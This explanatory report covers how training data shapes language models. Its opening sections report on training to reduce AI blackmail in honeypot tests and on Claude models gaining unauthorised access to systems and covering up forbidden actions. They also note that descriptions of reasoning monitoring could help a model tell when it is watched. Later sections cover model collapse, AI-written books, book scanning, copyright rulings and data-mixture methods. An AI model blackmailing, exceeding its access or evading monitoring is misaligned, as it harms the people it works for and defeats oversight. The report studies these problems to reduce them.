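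A likely reason is that a model can fit honeypot examples with a narrow rule. If every example includes a goal, a threat and an unethical way out, the model can learn to refuse whenever those features appear together. The rule is useless when the temptation looks different. Advice on copyright disputes and workplace conflicts has no such common pattern, so the model has to learn more general reasons to produce good answers. Training on honeypots also spoils the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on them and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in other ways as well.)

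The effect of the advice examples depended on how their responses were written as well as on their subject. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes as a detailed statement of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, which was hardly better than with no training. The honeypot responses were not rewritten this way, so some of the advantage of the advice examples probably comes from better answers.

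### Constitution documents and better stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. The documents resembled ordinary pretraining text and did not target the honeypots. With the best mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the comparison.

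The improvement survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, in a model the size of Claude Haiku. Models also learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same content arranged as conversations. But they learned a good deal about Claude's character without fully adopting it, and gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

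Two differences may explain why stories helped here but did so little for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories described the AI character's reasoning and feelings at length, including how it set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations, while in many of the stories Tice and colleagues used, the good character was a companion in someone else's plot. The models also differed, and a commercial model may be better than one with 6.9 billion parameters at applying a lesson from an ordinary conversation to a dilemma about blackmail.

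The tests may also matter, because a blackmail scenario resembles fiction, with an affair, a secret and a threatened character. Stories could therefore influence a model's behaviour in that scenario more than its answers to multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked. Training the same model on both sets of stories and giving it both tests would help separate these explanations.

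### How far the training carries over

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a later assessment from Anthropic's own researchers, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update first gives practical reasons for studying what happens inside models: Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

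The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training texts generalize better than others, but they tested this mainly on three kinds of fictional dilemma and an automated assessment, while Lindsey's judgment concerns a wider range of behaviour. A method can be much better than training on the test and still leave many situations uncovered. The earlier experiment with documents that excused cheating also suggests that documents alone may not change a model's values.

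Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that Claude models still had alignment problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

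By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the methods evidently did not remove these problems. The problems also don't look much like the plot of a film about rebellious machines. An agent that breaks into a computer because it is fixed on completing its assignment may have learned this from being rewarded for completed assignments. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

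### Whether to remove discussion of AI risk

If accounts of misaligned AI can make a model behave worse, a developer might leave them out of its training data. The main evidence for doing so is the filtered model's lower scores. A detailed description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning carries a more specific risk, because it could help the model work out when they are watching. This is a reason to remove such technical passages, as developers may do with instructions for making weapons, even if fiction has no effect.

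Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, which strengthens the case against removing everything. When Tice and colleagues added good examples throughout training, filtering lowered the score from 9.2% to 4.2% before post-training. After post-training, filtering made little consistent difference. The score fell from 9.3% to 7.3% with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, but rose from 13.2% to 15.6% without a system prompt.

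A crude filter would also remove some of the most useful text. Many of the documents about good conduct describe an AI system that considers deceiving people and decides against it, so they contain the words a keyword filter looks for. The filter in the study even removed a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. A model that never trained on such material would be less useful to people studying AI risk, and the subject could still appear in a prompt or a search result.

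The evidence also doesn't give people a good reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Developers choose what to train on and can add better examples, and Silverbook himself thinks any plan that depends on a friendly internet is doomed. Tice and colleagues suggest adding accounts of good conduct, putting existing accounts of misconduct in context, and removing only especially harmful material. That seems sensible, although they did not test the whole combination.

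For the library of 1,000 books, the amount and timing of text about AI misconduct matter more than whether any appears. Suppose 20 of the books are novels about treacherous AI. Their 2.4 million tokens would probably have little effect if the developer mixed them into general training. But rewriting every book 50 times would turn the 20 novels into 120 million tokens, almost a quarter of the misconduct text that raised the small model's score to 74%. The developer could rewrite those novels fewer times, keep them away from the end of training, and have the new versions explain why the characters' choices were wrong.

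## AI-written text and the supply of usable books

Recent books can teach a model things it doesn't know, but AI models now write a growing share of them. An AI-written guide to Kelmouth might be dated August 2026 and still recommend the ferry, because the model that wrote it finished training in April. A developer assembling the library of 1,000 books therefore has to find out which books were written by people, and then obtain those legally at an affordable price.

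### How much new text AI writes

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detection program over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and released between January 2023 and March 2026. None came with a disclosure about whether AI had written any of the text.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of the top-selling 5% |
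|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

These averages understate the recent share. Books in the last row accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 but about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, so picking popular titles protects a developer less than it used to.

The detector, Pangram, had a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% in a test on separate texts. A novel contains many passages, though, and one flagged passage is enough to move a book out of the first row. If a human-written novel has 250 passages and each has an independent 0.04% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

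1 − 0.9996²⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Some books in the middle row may therefore contain no AI text. Isolated errors are unlikely to push a book past 25%, so the last row is more reliable. The detector may also miss AI text more often than the test suggests, since *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

The Week's *When bots write books* reports a higher figure from the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found AI-generated text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon, up from 23% in 2023. They checked 1,000-word previews instead of whole books. Their sample covered many more kinds of book, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only genre fiction and left out titles with almost no sales. The two results are compatible if AI text is most common in books that hardly anyone buys.

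The increase in new books has not necessarily reduced the number of good ones. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Average quality, measured mainly by the number of reader ratings, fell. But the 200th-best book in a typical category and month was better than before, because there were so many more books to choose from. The top 100 did not improve significantly.

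Traditional publishers select their books, but selection doesn't fully keep out AI-written text. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Hachette dropped in 2026 when an outside analysis concluded that AI had written most of it.

On the web, the measured share depends heavily on the definition. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite classed about half of new English-language articles as mostly AI-written. It put its detector's false-positive rate at 4.2% and its false-negative rate at 0.6%, which allows a simple correction:

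true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Correcting for errors of that size changes a measured share of 50% to 48%, so they hardly matter here. The search-software company Ahrefs found some AI text in 74% of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025, but only 2.5% of the pages seemed to be entirely AI-written.

### How rare cases disappear

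Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose people have written 100 texts about why small ports declined. In 90 of them the cause is new roads, in nine it is silt, and in one it is a quarrel between two brothers who owned the boats. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new texts. The next model trains only on those, writes another 100, and so on.

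If a share p of the texts gives some explanation, the chance that none of the next N texts mentions it is:

(1 − p)ᴺ

For the quarrel, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the quarrel survives, it may appear in one text or in three, and the next round starts from that number. If it disappears, no later model can learn it, because it is no longer in the training data.

| Generations of models | Chance that the quarrel has disappeared |
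|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 5 | about 73% |
| 10 | about 84% |

More common explanations last longer but can also disappear. The chance of losing the silt explanation is less than 1 in 10,000 in the first generation, but about one in five by the tenth. Each model in this example correctly copies the proportions it received, so sampling alone removes the rare explanations.

Real models add errors of their own. They can't represent their training text perfectly, and developers often set them to favour probable tokens, which makes unusual statements even rarer.

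In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the training set, fine-tuned the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

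### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Developers don't normally throw away their old data, and the main reply to Shumailov and colleagues starts from this fact. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the training data in each round with adding the new synthetic data to everything already there. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the error after n rounds exactly or place a limit on it. Relative to the error after the first round, it is:

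replacing: n

adding: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds, replacing the old data makes the error ten times as large, while adding to the old data makes it at most 1.55 times as large, and never more than 1.65 times however many rounds follow. When data is added, the newest batch in round n makes up only 1/n of the total, so its random errors shift the model by only 1/n as much. The error depends on the square of that shift, so the batch adds only 1/n² as much error. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, with a loss that rose when data was replaced and stayed nearly flat when it was added.

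In the ports example, the human text about the quarrel would stay in the corpus. After ten rounds, at worst, it would be one text in 1,100. The experiments on repeated exposure suggest that this is rare enough for a model to learn it badly, but a developer could still find it and give it more weight.

Later results are less reassuring about quality. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that in a regression problem even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. "Collapse" here means that improvement levels off, not that the model deteriorates round after round, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier reply. It assumes that the synthetic examples have a consistent flaw, which more data of the same kind can't average away. That assumption would not hold if a developer removed or down-weighted the flawed examples.

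*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,000 trained language models and found that the type of synthetic text mattered. With a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch gave a notably higher loss in many subjects when used alone, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that model collapse predicts. The experiment covered only one generation of synthetic text, so it can't show the effects of training over many generations.

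This helps explain why synthetic documents can be valuable even though AI-written books are a nuisance. The rewritten versions of the Kelmouth history are based on a human-written source. The developer knows which model wrote them, can check their dates against the original, and decides how many to include. The developer has none of these controls over an undisclosed AI novel in a bookshop, and the novel's author may have given the model only a one-line premise.

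Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some evidence that books with substantial AI text are less original. They measured how much of a book consists of rare expressions that already occur in other books. An expression counted as rare if it appeared in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Among the 50 top-selling books in each group, these expressions covered 45.0% of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.7% in books with none. For 200 award-winning novels, the figure was 19.1%. Google Books may itself include AI-written volumes, so the matching expressions may not come from human authors. The measure also covers only wording, so a book that scores as unoriginal can still report new facts.

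### Buying and scanning

A developer can avoid most AI writing by buying books printed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* and Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, attribute the demand for older books to the fear that AI text degrades models. That is only a partial explanation, because the experiments above indicate that a moderate amount of AI text added to a mostly human corpus is unlikely to ruin a model. Many old books are also valuable because their text is not available online.

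Anthropic, the best-documented buyer, started in 2024 for other reasons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated books, then grew uneasy about training on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse.

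Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. The company kept a searchable file of each book and chose subsets for training, so buying a book did not mean that every model trained on it. (Poor scans would have reduced what the models learned.)

More than a year later, unsealed documents revealed the programme's internal name, Project Panama. Literary Hub, citing *The Washington Post*, quotes a planning document that describes an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and adds that the company did not want this known. Proposals from scanning firms mentioned 500,000 to two million books in six months, according to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), which also relies on the *Post*. These figures don't show how many books were actually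 scanned.

Amazon runs a similar operation. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that a bookseller hid a tracking device in an order, which ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. In *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, also from 404 Media, a worker there says staff check barcodes to remove duplicates, slice off the spines, and feed the pages through one of 20 to 25 scanners. The stock included former library books and pallets of new Japanese books. Amazon told GeekWire only that it buys books to improve its products and services. AI training is the most likely purpose, but the company has not confirmed it.

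There is less evidence of a wider trade. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam*, describes an email from an organisation called 2077AI that asked for 3,001 titles. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, among the last published before ChatGPT. The bookseller ignored the email, and 2077AI did not explain its purpose to the reporter. The database company ISBNdb advertised bulk book purchases for AI training, as 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July 2026, but then withdrew the offer. In a statement on its website, which 404 Media quoted, ISBNdb denied ever having bought, scanned or sold a book and said its advertisement was a test of market interest.

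### Rumours about rare copies

In the summer of 2026, these reports merged into a story that AI companies were destroying the last copies of rare books. *AI companies are destroying rare books* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) makes a similar claim in its headline, but the article begins with booksellers' suspicions about anonymous orders. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, writing on the blog TechnoLlama, looked for evidence that anyone had destroyed a unique book and found none.

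He wrote before the Amazon investigation, which supported part of the story by showing that a book its seller considered rare reached a building where workers cut up books. The tracker does not prove that they cut up that one, and a "rare" book can be hard to find without being irreplaceable. Booksellers also said that the bulk orders never included the rarest books, those old enough to predate ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions.

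Anthropic says it does not buy or destroy rare or antiquarian books. Snopes (2026) questioned this because internal documents showed that Turvey had agreed to prioritise "less common books". A spokesperson then distinguished valuable collectors' items from books that are hard to find, such as professional and reference works. The denial therefore does not rule out destroying scarce books that are not valuable collectors' items. Snopes kept its rating of "mostly true" for the claim that AI companies scan and destroy books, including rare ones.

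Destroying one copy of a scarce academic book that has 75 copies in libraries is a much smaller loss than destroying the only known copy of an eighteenth-century edition. Nobody has shown that an AI company destroyed an only known copy, though people outside these companies don't have a full list of what was destroyed. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reports that advocacy groups have asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether destroying books is an unfair method of competition.

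### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". In June 2025 Judge William Alsup reached three separate conclusions in *Bartz v. Anthropic*:

- Training Claude on the authors' books was fair use.
- Scanning print books that Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use.

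The second conclusion gives a company a reason to destroy what it scans. Guadamuz points out that the ruling does not require destruction, but a company that keeps the paper copy has two copies and needs a different legal argument. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance argues that no such loophole exists and that this single decision ignored binding precedent from the appeals court above it (Copyhype, 2026).

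The third conclusion exposed Anthropic to enormous damages, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. AP (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of them. The judge set aside roughly $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The payment compensates for piracy but does not license future training.

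Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case that revealed Meta's experiments with pirated books. Meta won on the training claim, but only because the thirteen authors had made weak arguments and offered little evidence. The decision binds no other authors. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought the most promising argument was market dilution, in which AI-written books crowd out human-written ones.

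Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of released books in their sample grew 38.3-fold by early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. The first figure is a running total that starts in the first quarter of 2023, so even a constant rate of releases would have produced a 13-fold increase over the same 13 quarters.

Their comparison of each book's first 90 days on sale is more convincing. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in seven of eight genres, even for books with no detected AI text. It rose by 35% in the group covering fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common. Genres differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI text caused the declines. A major publisher, which has an interest in the argument, supplied the sales data. An author would also still have to connect the lost sales to a particular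 company's copying.

Both rulings came from trial judges in one federal district, so other courts need not follow them. Guadamuz counted more than 120 AI copyright cases in progress in mid-2026. The law also differs abroad. An Oxford specialist quoted by The Next Web said that in Britain, both building the collection and training on it require permission. Guadamuz thinks the European Union's exceptions for data mining would probably allow the scanning. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorized, and held that the data mining exceptions did not cover the memorized lyrics.

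### Which books are cheap and legal to use

Some publishers sell licences. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal to license their books for AI training for three years at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. The table compares the cost of 1,000 books at that price with the cost of getting them from other sources. It assumes 300 pages per book, $5 for a used copy, $30 for a new one, and 10 cents a page for scanning, which is near the bottom of the range that SmarterArticles gives.

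| Source | Cost of 1,000 books | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain scans | Little or nothing | In the United States, nothing published after 1930 |
| Used print copies, scanned | $35,000 | Few used copies of recent books |
| New print copies, scanned | $60,000 | Relies on a contested ruling |
| Licensed files | $5 million | Needs consent and expires |

The cheapest sources are the least useful for updating a model. Public-domain books contain old facts and prejudices, and second-hand booksellers take years to build up stock of any title. Bulk buyers who order by ISBN also tend to miss books published before about 1970, when ISBNs came into general use. Books from 1931 to 1970 are therefore awkward to obtain, since many are still in copyright and few have ISBNs.

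By contrast, recent books are easy to identify, but they are expensive to use and may contain AI text. A rule against using anything printed after 2021 would avoid the AI text, but it would also exclude the 63% of recent novels in which Chakrabarty and colleagues detected none, along with the Kelmouth history. Sellers usually license e-books under terms that can restrict copying, and Alsup's ruling on scanning concerned print books that Anthropic owned.

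Rewriting the library of 1,000 recent books with a small model and training another on the results would take roughly $2,200 of computing, as estimated earlier. Even new print copies of the books would cost far more than that, and at licence prices the books would cost more than 2,000 times as much as the computing.

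## Choosing and weighting texts for training

A developer who has bought 1,000 books must decide how much of the training to devote to them. If each book is used once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the books make up 0.0008% of the text, which is probably too little for a model to learn many facts found only in them. The developer can raise this share by repeating the books, rewriting them, or saving them for a short stage near the end of training. Each method leaves less training time for other text, so developers use small models to estimate which proportions work best.

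### Finding a mixture with small models

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the Allen Institute for AI developed to set the data mixture for its Olmo 3 models. Suppose the sources are web pages, code and books, and the developer cares about one test each of general knowledge, programming and understanding stories.

The developer first trains small "proxy" models, each on a different mixture. Chen and colleagues trained models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. They found that the number of models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1) models for m sources, or 12 for the three sources here.

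Next, the developer fits a formula for each test that predicts the score from the proportions:

score on test i ≈ cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + aᵢ₂p₂ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

The proportions p₁ to pₘ add up to 1, and fitting the formula gives cᵢ and the coefficients a. Scores are in bits per byte, a form of next-token loss on the correct answers, so lower is better. For example, web pages and code might have no effect on the stories test, while raising the share of books from 10% to 30% lowers the exponential part from 0.74 to 0.41. The coefficient for books would then be −3, because exp(−3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.74 and exp(−3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.41.

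To keep the arithmetic simple, let each test depend on one source only:

general knowledge = 0.5 + exp(−2 · web)

programming = 0.5 + exp(−4 · code)

stories = 0.5 + exp(−3 · books)

The developer then looks for the proportions with the lowest average score. At the best mixture, moving a little training from one source to another no longer helps, so 2 · exp(−2 · web), 4 · exp(−4 · code) and 3 · exp(−3 · books) must be equal. They are equal at about 32% web pages, 33% code and 35% books.

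There may not be enough books for that. If the main run has 100 billion tokens and the books are the rewritten library of 6 billion tokens, a share of 35% means nearly six passes over them. Chen and colleagues therefore limit the share of each source:

pⱼ ≤ k · Nⱼ / R

Here Nⱼ is the number of tokens in the source, R is the number of training tokens in the main run, and k is the largest number of passes allowed. The table uses k = 4.

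| Mixture | Web | Code | Books | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly web pages | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.115 |
| Best, with unlimited passes | 32% | 33% | 35% | 0.881 |
| Best, with the rewritten library | 39% | 37% | 24% | 0.891 |
| Best, with the original library | 55% | 45% | 0.5% | 0.996 |

Chen and colleagues found that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best when they trained larger models. They got better results by adding a small penalty for moving away from the sources' natural proportions, which makes the choice less sensitive to errors in the fit.

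The last step is to test the mixture at scale. With 64 sources, models with 1 billion parameters scored about 12% better on average across 52 tests than a model trained on the natural proportions. The best one matched that model's final score in a third of the training steps. The range of tests matters because a corpus can improve one skill and not another, as Vaira and colleagues found.

A developer who adds the library to a tested mixture of 63 sources can keep the old proportions fixed relative to each other, treat the 63 sources as one, and search only for the balance between them and the library. By the 3(m + 1) rule, this takes 9 proxy models, compared with 195 for a full search over all 64 sources. Over five changes to the sources, this shortcut gave 95% of the full search's improvement with 74% fewer models. It works less well when the new source affects the same tests as the old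 ones.

### When small models mislead

The method depends on small proxy models ranking mixtures in the same order as a large model. The rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.90 for proxies with 30 million parameters, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. Difficult skills may need even larger proxies. According to *Decouple Searching from Training*, a 2026 paper on mixtures, tiny models train too little to give accurate results for mathematics and code. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes experiments that each used about 60 proxies of roughly 500 million parameters, with 60 billion training tokens per proxy.

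Scarce text causes a more specific error, because a short trial repeats a small source fewer times than the full run will and so underestimates the harm from repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed web pages with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, almost as many as the library. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and 3.7 billion training tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or about five passes. A trial one-sixteenth as long pointed to training on WikiText alone, which meant two passes in the trial but would have meant 32 in the full run.

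The remedy is to shrink the source along with the trial. If the trial uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the articles, each article appears as many times as it would in the full run. This cut the error in the estimated share from 85 percentage points to 10. Running two ordinary trials of different lengths and extending the trend was about as accurate, but used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%.

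Shrinking the source made the estimate worse for models with 30 million parameters. These models did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and the smaller source gave them too little varied text to learn from. Chen and colleagues' proxies are the same size, so their separate limit on passes is a sensible precaution. Zhou and colleagues also scored mixtures only on text like the scarce source, so 15% may be too high for a model with wider uses.

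Researchers disagree about how much the best mixture depends on model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that larger models improved faster on factual text than on mathematics, which implies that the best proportions shift as models grow. But *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports almost the same ranking of mixtures at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Both findings can be right, because *Domain2Vec* compared mixtures 20 percentage points apart, and their order could stay the same even if the best proportions shifted by several points.

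### Shares too small to learn from

A model may learn almost nothing from a good source if that source is too small a share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with educational web pages in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. One set had 1.28 million biographies of about 100 tokens each, or about 128 million tokens, again close to the size of the library.

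In one experiment, models with 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up 30% of the text, each one appeared about 75 times, and the model could recall almost none of the facts. At 40%, each appeared about 100 times, and accuracy reached 80%. The number of appearances does not explain the jump, because when biographies made up 20% of the text and training ran longer, each appeared about 200 times and accuracy stayed near zero. A 70-million-parameter model, trained on a smaller set at the same share, learned almost nothing from about 3,000 appearances.

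Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training lowers the total loss most by using capacity where it helps most, and in a small model the common patterns of web text offer more than a rare fact does. A larger model has already captured most of those patterns, so facts become worth storing. The biographies are all about equally frequent, which is why they cross the threshold together:

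minimum frequency of a fact ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one was 1.15, so a model twice as large can learn facts that appear a little less than half as often. Chang and colleagues attributed a similar threshold to forgetting between exposures, and both mechanisms may operate.

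The date of the last Kelmouth ferry might appear once in 15 trillion tokens. The 410-million-parameter model needed each biography to appear about once every 370 million tokens. If the measured exponent held at 70 billion parameters, a model of that size would need the date to appear once every 137 billion tokens, or 110 times in the whole corpus, so fifty rewritten versions of the book would not be enough. This estimate is very rough. The thresholds of the 70- and 410-million-parameter models differ less than the formula predicts, and extrapolating from that smaller difference gives more than 1,000 appearances.

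A model's knowledge of real books would not jump so suddenly, because the model would first learn the facts that are repeated often or also appear on the web. Gu and colleagues make the same point about Wikipedia, but they expect the threshold to apply to each fact separately.

They also tested two remedies that keep the source's share the same. The first discards part of the source so that the rest appears more often. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. The second adds the facts in a very short form. In a test on real Wikipedia biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts when the researchers added bare lists of names, birth dates and occupations, equal to 30% of the original text.

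If the library can't have a larger share of the training data, rewriting 500 of the books 100 times each might teach the model more than rewriting all 1,000 books 50 times each. Adding a short list of dated events from each book would take fewer resources.

### How often to repeat scarce text

The usual limit of four passes goes back to Muennighoff and colleagues, who found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as an equal amount of new text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives the simplest version of the formula behind this, in which each pass over n tokens is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before:

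value of all passes = n · (1 + δ + δ² + …), which approaches n / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.8, four passes are worth 2.95n, and no number of passes is worth more than 5n. In practice, the loss starts to rise after too many passes. The formula doesn't capture this, because under it an extra pass can be useless but never harmful.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost directly by training otherwise identical models on repeated and new text. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than that single pass. Relative to an equal amount of new text, the extra loss in bits per byte was:

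extra loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) · parameters / different tokens

When a model with 300 million parameters trains on 1.5 billion different tokens, four passes over those tokens give z = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.012. Sixteen passes give z = 3 and an extra loss of about 0.066.

A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of new text after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. The best number of passes over a fixed collection is lower for larger models. For a collection of 1 billion tokens, it was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion.

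The effect of repeating text in training also depends on the kind of text. A small model trained on 200 million tokens of code got noticeably worse by the 16th pass, while one trained on the same amount of text from books did not. The spacing of the repeats matters even more. Repeating each portion several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole collection before repeating any of it.

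These models were small, and Chai and Xiong left out weight decay, a common technique that reduces the harm from repetition, so the exact numbers may not carry over. They also measured how well models predict new text, which is a different goal from recalling the books. When only part of the training text repeats, the harm to general ability is much smaller. Halving the size of the repeated part reduces that harm by slightly more than half for the same number of passes. A model could therefore train on the library many times within a large mixture without losing much general ability.

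Many passes over the same text would still be a poor way to teach the model the ferry's date, because rewritten text worked better than repetition in the earlier experiments. Even splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass can help. This lowered the loss after 16 passes by 0.15 bits per byte, although it did slight harm at four passes or fewer.

### Saving good text for the end

Developers often save scarce, high-quality text for midtraining, the short final stage of pretraining. The main advantage is that the text makes up a larger share of the training data at that stage. The rewritten library's 6 billion tokens are 0.04% of a 15-trillion-token corpus but 12% of a final stage of 50 billion tokens. A version of the ferry's date would then appear about once every billion tokens instead of once every 300 billion, which is more often than necessary under either of the rough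 estimates above.

A model also has less time to forget text it sees late in training. If the rate of forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured holds over long runs, placing a text 1,000 steps before the end instead of 100,000 preserves an additional half of the original gain. Li and colleagues add that large amounts of poor web text can weaken the abilities a model builds late in training, so quality matters more than quantity, as it did in the update experiments of Öncel and colleagues.

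Few studies directly measure the benefit of putting good text last. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used proxy models to choose a different mixture for each stage of training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on 25 billion tokens did better over 13 tasks than one trained on the best fixed mixture the older method could find. This supports changing the mixture during training, but does not isolate the effect of putting good text last.

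In the Norwegian experiment, adding non-fiction books and newspapers at the end of training helped almost as much as using the extended corpus from the start, though the model that received them late also received extra training. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI conduct had more effect when added at the very end than roughly ten times as much text spread throughout training. None of these experiments trained two models on the same books, one early and one late, with everything else equal.

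A large share in the final stage of training can also damage the model. When Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model with real biographies as 20% of the text, they stopped after 20 billion tokens because its loss on general text had reached their limit, a rise that corresponds to a drop of about 2% on other tests. At 12%, the rewritten library would be uncomfortably close to that share, so the developer should track general ability during the final stage and be ready to reduce the library's share.

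### Leaving text out

Sometimes it is best to leave a source out of training entirely. When Chen and colleagues divided web pages by topic, they got better results if they left whole topics out of the training data for some proxy models, probably because this let them identify topics that contributed nothing. A developer may also leave out useful text because it is dangerous.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strict version of their filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts,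 and removed about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

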